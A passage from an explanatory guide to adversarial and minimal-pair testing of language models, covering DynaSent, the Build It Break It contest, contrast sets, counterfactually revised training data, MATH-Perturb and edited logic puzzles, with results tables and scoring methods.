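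The automatic pairs had few giveaway words, but word overlap was a strong artifact, since pairs that shared many words were usually entailments. In the news pairs found by search, entailments shared 47% of their words on average, compared with 22% for contradictions. Harvesting had worked better for DynaSent, probably because a sentiment example needs only one sentence. For inference, a program has to find two sentences that are related in an interesting way, and the methods of 2020 often found near-copies or sentences with little connection.

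### Newer models and DynaSent

Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, tested later models on both rounds of DynaSent. He first trained ELECTRA, a small model from 2020, and one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 102,000 labelled sentences, most of them from DynaSent. He gave another version of GPT-4o only a one-line instruction. The table also includes Potts and colleagues' estimates of human performance.

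| | Round 1 (F1) | Round 2 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA Large, with training | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, instruction only | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o, with training | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 |

ELECTRA did nine points worse on the sentences that testers wrote than on the harvested ones, whereas GPT-4o without training did about equally well on both. One explanation is that the testers found weaknesses of small models like RoBERTa, which GPT-4o mostly lacks. Another is that ELECTRA's training data contained six times as many harvested sentences (round 1) as tester-written ones (round 2).

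Training raised GPT-4o's scores by at least nine points. Some of this gain may have come from learning how DynaSent's labellers distinguished neutral from the other labels, since that distinction is partly conventional.

If matching the human score counts as solving a round, a 2024 model had solved round 1 and come within a point on round 2. However, the human scores are deliberately low. They give full weight to one person who disagreed with the other four, and 116 of the 244 people who checked the round 2 evaluation sentences never disagreed with the majority.

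GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so DynaSent is no longer a good place to look for their weaknesses. Researchers still use it to test how models handle unfamiliar text. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the sentiment tests in BOSS, a collection in which developers train a model on one source, such as Amazon reviews, and test it on others. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) points out that DynaSent's test sets exclude mixed sentences while its training sets contain thousands, which matters to anyone who trains on it.

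Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between starting texts and empty boxes with a current chat model, but recent work gives human testers other kinds of help. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) treats human testers as indispensable because programs that generate difficult inputs have limited creativity and coverage. In its method, developers and subject experts test a system against written rules for how it should behave. A rule gives testers a subject but little wording to copy, so it should lead to fewer near-copies than a review sentence does, though it may also make testers more likely to repeat a favourite trick.

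### Choosing starting texts and checking how testers use them

The best starting texts come from the kind of writing the model will have to handle. Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent datasheet*, warn against assuming that a model trained on their review sentences will work on job evaluations or medical notes. The same caution applies to failures, since testers who edit restaurant reviews will mostly find mistakes about restaurants. Using several sources, as Nie and colleagues did in their third round, should reduce this problem.

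Each text should make sense by itself. DynaSent contains the sentence *With Alex, I never got that feeling*, which could be praise or a complaint depending on what came before it. Organisers should also check that they are allowed to publish the texts. Potts and colleagues could not say whether Yelp's terms of use extend to the sentences in DynaSent, and they note that a reader could trace a sentence taken from Yelp back to the original review and the business it describes.

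Labels from the original source need checking too. Potts and colleagues asked crowdworkers to relabel film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Of the 229 sentences that the treebank labeled neutral, the crowdworkers agreed with that label for only 44 and considered 121 clearly positive or negative. If a tester relies on a wrong label when making a small edit, the edited sentence may be mislabeled too.

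Organisers benefit from running the target model on every starting text before testers see it. If the model already gets a text wrong, a tester can change one unimportant word and collect a bonus for a failure the edit didn't cause. Organisers can keep such texts as harvested failures once other people have confirmed the answers, and give testers only texts the model gets right.

Each starting text should go to one tester and be used once. Potts and colleagues intended this for DynaSent, but their system repeated a few texts, so they limited the test set to sentences whose starting text nobody else had received. If two testers edit the same review sentence, and one result goes into the training data and the other into the test set, the model will have seen most of the test sentence during training. A search for identical sentences, which Potts and colleagues also ran, would not catch this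 because the two edits differ. It is safest to assign every starting text to either training or testing before anyone edits it.

Public texts carry a further risk with chat models. Developers train these models on large amounts of web text, so a model may have seen the original review, and a light edit may then test its memory as much as its understanding. Unpublished or very recent texts avoid this risk.

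During testing, organisers can calculate the normalised edit distance between each tester's sentences and the starting texts. A tester whose distances are all close to 1 is probably ignoring those texts. Other signs are the same phrase appearing in edits of unrelated texts, or a sentence that could not plausibly have come from its source, such as *once upon a time the model made a super decision*, which is in DynaSent's training data. These testers are in effect working with an empty box, so their sentences need the same checks for repeated tricks as sentences written without a starting text.

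Distances that are always close to 0 suggest the opposite problem. The tester may be adding *not* to sentence after sentence, or swapping names and prices without changing anything that matters. Because long additions inflate the distance, organisers should also check how many of the original words the tester kept, and read a sample of the sentences beside their starting texts. A tester who keeps nearly every word and adds the same ending each time is repeating one trick, even if the reviews vary.

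Organisers can also test whether starting texts help their own testers find more failures, which the DynaSent pilots did not measure. They can give testers an empty box in a randomly chosen tenth of the tasks and record the validated model error rate and the time per failure in each condition.

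## Minimal pairs that isolate a cause

Ettinger and colleagues organised a 2017 contest, Build It Break It, The Language Edition, that used minimal edits to find out why systems fail. Each test was a minimal pair consisting of an original sentence and a slightly changed version.

### Writing a pair

Teams of "builders" entered systems for a language task, and teams of "breakers" wrote pairs of sentences to make those systems fail. In the sentiment task, breakers received 500 sentences from film reviews. They chose a sentence, edited it and gave the correct label for both versions. The organisers encouraged them to explain each edit. Breakers could see how the systems had labelled a separate set of 500 sentences. Unlike testers on Dynabench, they couldn't try out their edits, so they had to predict which ones would cause errors.

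A useful pair meets two requirements:

1. The system gets one sentence right and the other wrong.
2. The difference between the sentences is specific enough to identify the cause.

A pair that meets the first requirement "breaks" the system, whichever of the two sentences the system gets wrong.

The contest's web page, *Build It, Break It*, compares a weak pair with a better one. Changing *Every actor in this movie is horrible* to *Every actor in this movie is wonderful* reverses the label, but even a crude system would probably label both correctly. The better pair is *I love this movie!* and *I'm mad for this movie!*, because a simple system may misread *mad*. The page advises breakers to consider what they could conclude about a system that handled the first sentence but not the second.

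The other task tested whether systems could tell who did what to whom. In one example, the sentence says that the team UCD became champions *by beating St Vincents in the final*. The question is *Who beat someone?*, and the answer is *UCD*. A breaker could change the phrase to *when they beat St Vincents in the final*. The answer is still *UCD*, but a system that doesn't connect the pronoun to the team might answer *they*. Breakers could not change the question, and the answer had to remain in the sentence.

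### Scoring the breakers

For each system, the organisers multiplied its accuracy on ordinary development data by its break rate, the share of a team's pairs that broke it. They then averaged the results over all *N* systems:

score = (1/*N*) × sum of (accuracy × break rate)

Suppose a team's pairs break one system 50% of the time and another 70% of the time, and the systems' accuracies are 0.8 and 0.6. Multiplying each break rate by that system's accuracy gives 0.40 and 0.42, and the team's score is the average, 0.41.

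The formula weights by accuracy to give breakers more credit for defeating strong systems. A system that calls every sentence positive will break on every pair whose labels differ, even though it could never tell positive from negative. The weighting only partly corrects for this. If half the development sentences are positive, that system has an accuracy of 0.5, and a team that always reverses the label scores 0.50 against it, more than the 0.40 the team in the example scored against a much better system.

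### Results by system and team

Six sentiment systems took part, some of which the organisers added themselves.

| System | How it worked | Average F1 | Test cases that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Neural networks using single words and word pairs | 0.528 | 25.43% |
| Phrase-based CNN | Convolutional network trained on labelled phrases | 0.518 | 24.39% |
| Bag-of-ngrams | Simple classifier using sequences of up to three words | 0.510 | 24.74% |
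| Sentence-based CNN | Convolutional network trained on labelled sentences | 0.490 | 28.57% |
| DCNN | Convolutional network for sentences of any length | 0.483 | 25.09% |
| RNTN | Network that combines phrases according to grammar | 0.457 | 25.96% |

Strawman had the best F1 even though its creator intended it as a naive baseline. RNTN had the worst F1, but its break rate was about average. This is because a pair doesn't count as a break when the system gets both sentences wrong. Consistency, the share of pairs on which a system gets both sentences right, avoids this problem.

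Among the breakers, Utrecht University scored 31.17 and Ohio State University 28.66. Both teams wrote their pairs by hand. The University of Melbourne scored 19.28 with a program that chose words to replace, under some human supervision. VTeX, a company, scored 7.48 with 100 sentences it selected by hand from a neural network's output. Melbourne's program did as well as the two leading teams against the sentence-based CNN, which Melbourne had also built.

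Most successful pairs broke several systems. One Ohio State edit changed *a little too willing* to *just willing enough* and broke all six systems, which labelled both versions negative. Ettinger and colleagues could conclude fairly clearly that none of the systems had detected that *just willing enough* made the criticism a compliment. A Melbourne pair that reordered words broke four systems, some on the original sentence and some on the edited one, and the cause of these failures was much harder to identify.

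The organisers also found that some labels were questionable and that some edits changed far more than a minimal pair should. They recommended a stricter definition, outside review of the pairs, and checks by crowdworkers, perhaps only for labels that another team disputed. They also wanted several pairs for each linguistic phenomenon and suggested letting breakers write both sentences. A later contest on fact-checking systems, described by its organisers in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019), made validity part of the score by ranking breakers on a success rate adjusted for the share of their tests that reviewers accepted.

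### What the Ohio State team changed

*Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes the 99 pairs that the Ohio State team submitted and sorts the edits into four types.

| Type of edit | Original | Edited version | Systems wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and grammar (morphosyntax) | *made me laugh harder than any movie* | *made me laugh less than any movie* | 6 of 6 |
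| Literal meaning (semantics) | *just too dumb to make the grade* | *just dumb enough to make the grade* | 5 of 6 |
| Implied meaning (pragmatics) | *The performances are uniformly superb.* | *The marketing was uniformly superb.* | 6 of 6 |
| World knowledge | *As pretty and light as a feather on the wind.* | *As pretty and light as a brick on the wind.* | 5 of 6 |

On average, 72.6% of the pairs broke a given system. Pragmatic edits had the highest break rate and world-knowledge edits the lowest. The team did not test whether the differences between types were statistically significant, because every system received the same pairs and those pairs might not represent naturally occurring hard cases. Some constructions also had too few examples to support general conclusions. For instance, only two pairs used quotation marks to signal sarcasm, as in *Russell is "terrific" as coach Herb Brooks*,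 and both broke all six systems.

The 72.6% break rate is hard to reconcile with the team's official score of 28.66 out of 100. If the organisers had used that rate, the systems' average accuracy would be about 39%, worse than guessing. They probably divided the number of breaks by the 198 sentences instead of the 99 pairs. This would give a break rate of 36.3% and an average accuracy of about 79%, which is plausible. The break rates in the organisers' results would then need to be doubled, to between 49% and 57% of pairs.

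In 87 of the 99 pairs, the edit reversed the sentiment. A system that ignored every edit would give both sentences the same label and so break on all 87 of these pairs (88% of the total). The high break rate therefore mainly shows that the systems often failed to react to a change in meaning. None of the 12 pairs that kept the same sentiment, including the *mad* example, broke more than half the systems.

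One of the 12 changed *This is one of the worst movies of the year* to *This is not one of the worst movies of the year*. The team labelled both negative, and no system broke. Mahler and colleagues acknowledge that a system could have succeeded just by noticing *worst*, so success on this pair does not show that a system handled the negation.

### What the Utrecht team found

*Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, 2017), the winning team's paper, reports that most errors involved words that convey a judgement without being positive or negative in themselves. These included the adverbs *hardly*, *barely* and *supposedly*, and modal verbs such as *could*. Most systems correctly gave a positive label to a sentence calling *Munich* *more measured and classy* than its director's action films. When the team added *hardly* before *more*, only about half labelled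 the edited sentence negative. Almost all also missed the disappointment in *Pride and Prejudice could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation*.

Other edits changed whose opinion the sentence expressed. The team put a string of criticisms in quotation marks and added *What do they know*, so the writer was defending the film. The systems still treated the review as negative.

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil warn that other people might disagree with their labels, which they chose partly by asking themselves whether a comment would make them want to see the film. The Ohio State team's labels are open to the same objection. The team labeled *could have been a family blockbuster* as negative and *should have been a family blockbuster* as positive, but many readers would hear disappointment in both.

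An error that looks linguistic can also come from how a system processes text. Every system labelled *Ridiculous, confusing, vaguely noir-ish nonsense. A+* as negative. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil suspect that the systems removed characters such as the plus sign from the text before classifying it. A breaker could check by replacing *A+* with *Top marks*. If a system then labelled the sentence positive, that would indicate that it could use a favourable verdict that followed criticism, and that the grade itself had caused the error.

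### From a pair to a cause

Even a small edit changes several things. *I'm mad for this movie!* introduces *mad*, but it also removes *love*, adds a word and uses a rarer expression. A system might fail because it depended on *love*, regardless of what replaced it. The pronoun edit in the UCD sentence also changes *beating* to *beat* and creates a new clause. *When UCD beat St Vincents* would test those changes without the pronoun.

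That version is a control edit, which has the same side effects as the change being tested but leaves out the suspected cause. A set of controls for *mad* might look like this.

| Sentence | Right answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| *I'm mad for this movie!* | Positive | The system may misread *mad* |
| *I'm keen on this movie!* | Positive | It may depend on the word *love* |
| *I love this film!* | Positive | Even harmless changes may upset it |
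| *Audiences were mad for this movie!* | Positive | The problem with *mad* occurs in other sentences |

The case against *mad* is strong if the system fails on the first and last sentences but gets the other two right.

Edits that reverse the label need a different control, because a system can fail them by never changing its answer. The pair *horrible* and *wonderful*, described on the contest's page as too easy, can serve as that control. If a system changes its answer for that pair but not for sarcastic quotation marks, the quotation marks are more likely to be the problem.

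In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading an edit without a control can be. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they merely paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrase control, the first result could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

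A control edit should also change about as much text as the edit being tested, because paraphrasing more of the text can change more answers. In a test of a small Llama model on 100 medical cases, increasing the paraphrased share of the text from 5% to 60% raised the share of changed answers from 6% to 14% on one question about treatment and from 5% to 13% on another.

With paraphrases matched in this way, Yang and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions. They ran 120 statistical tests on two models, and only five found an effect larger than that of paraphrasing. All five involved the smaller model and an edit that added exclamation marks and expressive words such as *really*. Asking the same question repeatedly was not a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more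 than repeating the question did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than paraphrasing did.

The method can still detect real effects. When the researchers asked *Is this patient male?* after swapping the gender, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. The method also detected gender bias when Qwen models judged from a biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female reduced the models' preference for *professor*, but seldom by enough to change the answer. A break rate would have missed most of this effect, so testers should also record the model's probabilities when they can.

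These results don't prove that the models in the medical study were free of gender bias. The study used only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict.

A dataset can include control edits from the start. For *CONDAQA* (2022), a test of how models understand negation, crowdworkers rewrote each passage in three ways. One version preserved the meaning, one changed what the negation applied to, and one reversed the negation. If a model fails on the meaning-preserving version, its failure on either of the others is weaker evidence that it misunderstands negation.

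When an edit has several parts, a tester can try every combination. *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) uses eight versions of each sentence, one for each combination of three either-or choices. In one set, the clause begins with *who* or *that*, and *the politician* and *the campaign* are each present or absent. Comparing versions that differ in only one choice shows the effect of that choice and whether it depends on the others.

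A tester also needs several pairs for each hypothesis. Suppose harmless edits make a model fail 10% of the time. A single failure on a targeted edit is then weak evidence, but three failures in three attempts would happen by chance only once in a thousand. This assumes the failures are independent, so the pairs should come from different original sentences. Testing one pair on six similar systems does not provide six independent results.

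### Rare and unnatural words

*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that the two sentences in a pair should be matched for length and word frequency. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) measured how much frequency matters by rebuilding the pairs in BLiMP with common, rare and very rare words, keeping the grammatical contrasts the same. Each BLiMP pair contains a grammatical English sentence and an ungrammatical one, and a model succeeds if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

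Across seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, average accuracy fell only from 77.5% with common words to 76.0% with very rare ones. It fell much more on some contrasts. When the researchers asked models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on one set of passives fell 15 points from 91.4%. To tell that *Splicers weren't readjusted* is grammatical and *Splicers weren't flounced* is not, a model must have learned that *flounce* doesn't take an object. Accuracy fell little on agreement between words, as in *this book* and *these books*, because the word endings show which form is correct.

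The rare words made the test harder for people too. On contrasts where the models' scores had declined, three native speakers couldn't choose between the sentences 15.6% of the time with common words and 32.5% with very rare ones. When they did choose, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. White and Arase then kept only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence, and the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. So faulty or obscure sentences explained only part of the models' apparent weakness.

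The Ohio State team had also worried about naturalness, since unusual sentences probably break a system more easily, but had no way to measure it. A breaker who uses a rare word should try the same edit with a common one before concluding that the grammar caused the failure.

### Minimal pairs for recent models

Researchers still write minimal pairs for much stronger models, although many recent collections are partly automatic. *TatBLiMP* (2026) covers Tatar, which has no grammar program broad enough to generate good sentences. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers words like *ever* and *any*, which usually need a negative or a question around them. *BLiMPPI* had people review pairs in 17 languages, and 9.6% of their judgements were that a pair lacked the intended contrast. Models had been most strongly right or wrong on many of the reviewed pairs, so the figure may not represent the whole collection.

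The contest format has also survived. The *Challenge Sets Subtask* at WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, was inspired by Build It Break It. In its latest form, breakers write difficult examples for programs that judge translations, and WMT sends the breakers the programs' scores to analyze.

Implied meaning is still difficult for models in some of these tests. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tests short Japanese words such as *mo* ("also"), which signal something the speaker takes for granted. All but one of the models, which included GPT-5.2, had low accuracy on the 1,057 examples that depended on such assumptions. In *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of Quebec French pairs, many of the best models beat people by 20% or more on some formal rules of grammar but trailed them by about 10% on word meaning. These results resemble the Ohio State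 team's ranking of its edits, but the resemblance is only suggestive because that ranking came from much weaker systems and a different task.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models on difficult sentences, each paired with an easier control. Some were garden-path sentences, which readers at first misinterpret. For example, models read *The policeman saw the lights were off* and were asked *Did the policeman see the lights?* The control inserted *that* after *saw*. The expected answer was no, though one could argue that a person who sees that lights are off has seen the lights.

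With little reasoning, GPT-5 answered 46.8% of the garden-path questions correctly, compared with 93.7% for the other difficult structures. These were not validated failures, because people scored only 25.8% on the garden-path questions. They saw the sentences one word at a time, for half a second per word, and might have done better with more time. With more reasoning, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 29 to 55 points on each of the four garden-path types. Testers who use a reasoning model should record its reasoning setting and repeat each failed pair at a higher one before concluding that the model can't handle the construction.

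## Small edits that change the right answer

Most of the Ohio State team's edits reversed the correct label. Researchers have since built large tests from similar edits. Because these edits leave most of the text unchanged, they reveal when a model gives the answer that usually goes with familiar text.

One dataset pairs the question *Should uniforms be worn at school* with the argument that uniforms emphasise social divisions. The argument is against the proposal, but if an editor changes *worn* to *banned*, the same argument is in favour. A model that has only learned to associate the argument with opposition will give the old answer. Testers can also edit a text without changing the answer, as in *Human Adversarial QA* (Rahurkar, Olson and Tadepalli), but a model that ignores the edit passes that kind of test.

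### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a test item and one or more slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made contrast sets for ten existing datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. The decision boundary in the title separates inputs that have one right answer from inputs that have another. The people who edited the items used their own judgement, rather than a distance formula, to decide what counted as a small change.

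The method is a response to artifacts, which are accidental clues to the answer. An edited example keeps most of the original's clues but has a different answer, so a model that relies on those clues will answer incorrectly.

The editors first listed the abilities that a dataset was meant to test, then edited items from its test set with those abilities in mind. For DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, they added reasoning steps, reversed part of a question (*shortest* became *longest*) or changed the order of events.

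They did this without a model in the loop. Gardner and colleagues argue that people who see a model's answers while editing will start to tailor their edits to that model's quirks, but they accept trying a few early edits on a model to see which phenomena deserve attention. Editors who can't see a model's answers will probably find fewer failures per hour than testers who can, but the resulting failure rate is easier to interpret because nobody chose the items for having fooled a model.

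The editors were language researchers, usually the dataset's own creators. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours per 1,000 edits. Three people spent about 70 hours editing and checking 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes per review. Edits that changed a sentence's grammatical structure took 10 to 15 minutes each, because few sentences could be changed this way and still sound natural.

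### What each score tells a tester

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs, each with an original and one edited version. A model gets both right in 60 pairs, exactly one right in 30 and both wrong in 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (2 × 60 + 30) right answers out of 200 | 75% |
| Consistency | 60 pairs out of 100 | 60% |
| Break rate | 30 pairs out of 100 | 30% |

Accuracy measures how often the model is right on inputs like these, but not how its errors are distributed. A model that got both versions right in 75 pairs and both wrong in 25 would also score 75%, even though the edits never changed whether it was right.

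Consistency measures how often the model answered both the original and the edited version correctly. It is the best of the three figures for deciding whether to trust a model to make the distinction the edits test.

The break rate is the share of pairs in which the model got one version right and the other wrong, so the broken pairs are the ones to read when looking for a cause. The break rate can be low even when the model got both answers wrong in many pairs. For pairs, accuracy equals consistency plus half the break rate (here 60 + 15 = 75), so any two of these figures determine the third.

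None of them shows which version the model got wrong. If it missed the edited version in 25 of the 30 broken pairs and the original in 5, its accuracy is 85% on originals and 65% on edited versions, which suggests that it is repeating familiar answers. If the errors are split 15 and 15, it scores 75% on both. A tester who compared only those two averages would see no drop, although the model still got one version wrong in 30 pairs. Separate accuracy figures for originals and edits are therefore worth reporting, along with consistency.

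Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be consistent on 81% of pairs but only 59% of sets of five. With two possible labels, a model that guesses will be consistent on 25% of pairs.

### Results on ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues tested a model that was at or near the best available in 2020. Most scores in the table are percentages of right answers, but those for DROP and Quoref are F1 scores, which measure word overlap.

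| Dataset | Task | Edited examples | Score on original test | Score on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photos | 994 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Decide which event came first | 401 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Find which word a phrase belongs to | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
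| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer numerical questions on a passage | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions on a passage | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
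| MC-TACO | Judge how long or how often things happen | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on every dataset, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The drops aren't comparable between datasets because the models, the edits and the number of versions per set all differ.

The UD English results show why it is useful to measure consistency as well as accuracy. In *They demanded talks with local US commanders*, the last phrase modifies *talks*. The editor changed it to *with great urgency*, which modifies *demanded*. The model was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors had been unrelated, it would have got both sentences right in about 30% of pairs. It got both right in only 17.3%, and exactly one right in 76%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model had a fixed bias toward one word or the other and almost never changed its answer when the phrase changed.

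They also recorded the type of each edit, which helps locate a weakness. In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 on those that added a reasoning step but only 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. In the original dataset, questions about order usually followed the order of the passage, so the model had probably learned to rely on that.

The edited items might have been harder or less clear than the originals. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had edited. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb (compared with 9.6 for the models), 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM (4.6), 3.0 on ROPES (15.2) and 6.8 on Quoref (15.1). Extra difficulty could therefore account for a good part of the models' drop on Quoref, but very little of their drop on IMDb.

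A high score on a contrast set is weaker evidence than a low one. Editors can't cover every change that would matter, so a model may handle all the versions they thought of and still fail on another.

### Counterfactual revision by crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can also make these edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019), crowdworkers revised film reviews so that the opposite label applied, keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This is called counterfactual revision because the new text is what the reviewer might have written with the opposite opinion. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%.

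Some workers changed *3 stars out of 10* to *8 stars out of 10*. Others put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, or changed *fantastic* to *supposed to be fantastic*. Two workers revised each review, and they seldom made the same changes. Both workers edited only about a quarter of the places in the text that either one edited, and the overlap was smaller in longer reviews. A text can thus have several minimal edits, and a tester who tries only one may miss a weakness that another would reveal.

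The film reviews in Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets came from this collection, so the crowdworkers' and experts' edits can be roughly compared. After training on 19,000 reviews, BERT scored 88.3% on the crowdworkers' revisions. Gardner and colleagues' BERT, which did about as well as the first on the original reviews, scored 84.2% on the experts' revisions. The experts' edits were evidently somewhat harder for the model, though people classified 93.9% of a sample of them correctly.

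Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise 2,500 examples of natural language inference, changing either the premise or the hypothesis. A different group of workers then checked the labels. BERT, trained on the full set of about 500,000 ordinary examples, scored 90.4% on the originals, 74.3% on examples with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on examples with a revised premise.

Revising the premise probably lowered accuracy more because the artifacts in this dataset are in the hypotheses. A word such as *never* stays in the hypothesis and still suggests contradiction, while the new premise makes another label correct. A simpler model given only the hypotheses scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on examples with revised premises, which is far below chance. Editing the part of the input that a model is suspected of ignoring is therefore a good way to test it.

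### Does training on the edits help?

Kaushik and colleagues hoped that a model trained on both versions of a text would learn what distinguishes the labels. They trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all originals or half originals and half revisions, and tested it on several kinds of text.

| Test data | Trained on originals only | Trained on originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
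| Revised film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The revisions slightly lowered accuracy on film reviews and raised it by about four to five points on other kinds of text. The result was promising but came only from sentiment classification.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran a similar comparison for inference. They trained RoBERTa on either Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and revised examples or 8,300 ordinary ones, then tested it on inference examples from other kinds of writing. The revised data gave no advantage over the ordinary data. Adding revised examples to the 1,700 originals improved results, but so did adding ordinary examples.

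One test adds the phrase *and false is not true* to every hypothesis, which doesn't affect the right answer. The model trained with revisions did worse on this test than both the model trained on ordinary data and the one trained on the 1,700 originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction. The revised data was also less varied, with about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. If an edit takes as long to write as a new example, they see no obvious reason to collect edits for training, but they still recommend them for testing.

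Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for why training on edited examples can fail. Suppose editors change *eating* to *drinking* in *The two children near the lady are eating something*, which turns it from an entailment into a contradiction. A model trained on many such pairs can learn that only the verb matters, and it will then fail when someone changes *two* to *three*.

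They support this with a simple mathematical model. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and contains reliable cues and accidental ones. The average value of each cue is *yμ*, so it changes sign with the label. A complete edit reverses the label and moves every reliable cue to the average for the new label, but leaves the accidental cues unchanged. The accidental cues then have the same average for both labels across the originals and edits combined, and the best linear classifier ignores them.

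If the editor changes only some of the reliable cues, however, the rest look accidental and the classifier ignores them too. Joshi and He scale the reliable cues and the accidental cues to a combined strength of 1 each. They prove that training on the edits is then worse than training without them if the edited cues supply less than (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%, of the reliable cues' squared strength.

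Their experiments partly confirm this. They trained RoBERTa on 700 inference examples and 700 edits of a single type. After training on insertions, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on edits involving negation, where a model trained on ordinary data scored 69.3%. Training on more types of edit improved its results on other kinds of writing. Narrow edits don't always do harm, though. On BoolQ, training on word replacements beat ordinary training on all five types of edit tested.

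Differences in variety may also explain why revisions helped with sentiment and not with inference. Reversing the sentiment of a long film review usually requires changing several cues, whereas changing one word can be enough for an inference example. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) adds some support. It used a program to write looser revisions of film reviews. Models trained on these revisions did better on most tests with other kinds of text than models trained on crowdworkers' minimal edits, but worse on tests that people had edited.

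Variety matters for testing too. Testers can get it by listing the features that determine the answer (the verb, the number, the negation) and editing each in turn.

### Competition mathematics

The models in these experiments were small by today's standards. Researchers have since used the same method on much stronger models, often starting with originals that are widely available online and that a model may have memorised.

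For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. They made two versions of each problem, both with new answers. The simple version, which usually just changed the numbers, could still be solved by the original method. The hard version changed about as little text, but the original method no longer worked. A second person checked every answer. None of the models tested could run code.

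| Model | Original problems | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple edits act as a control. The best models' scores barely dropped on them, so these models weren't just repeating memorised answers. All 18 models in the study did worse on the hard edits.

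One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, were sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the first and third must each have been sitting next to the second. The answer becomes 1/36 because the second presenter must have been in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, and in three of those it treated the new condition as the old one.

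The newest models in this comparison date from early 2025, so the results don't show whether models of 2026 make the same mistakes.

### Famous puzzles and riddles made trivial

The hard edits in *MATH-Perturb* make problems more difficult, but Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made puzzles easier. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, they edited 97 well-known logic puzzles by hand until the answer was obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

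In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all become the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some mathematics. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a different yellow one, and all end up maroon.

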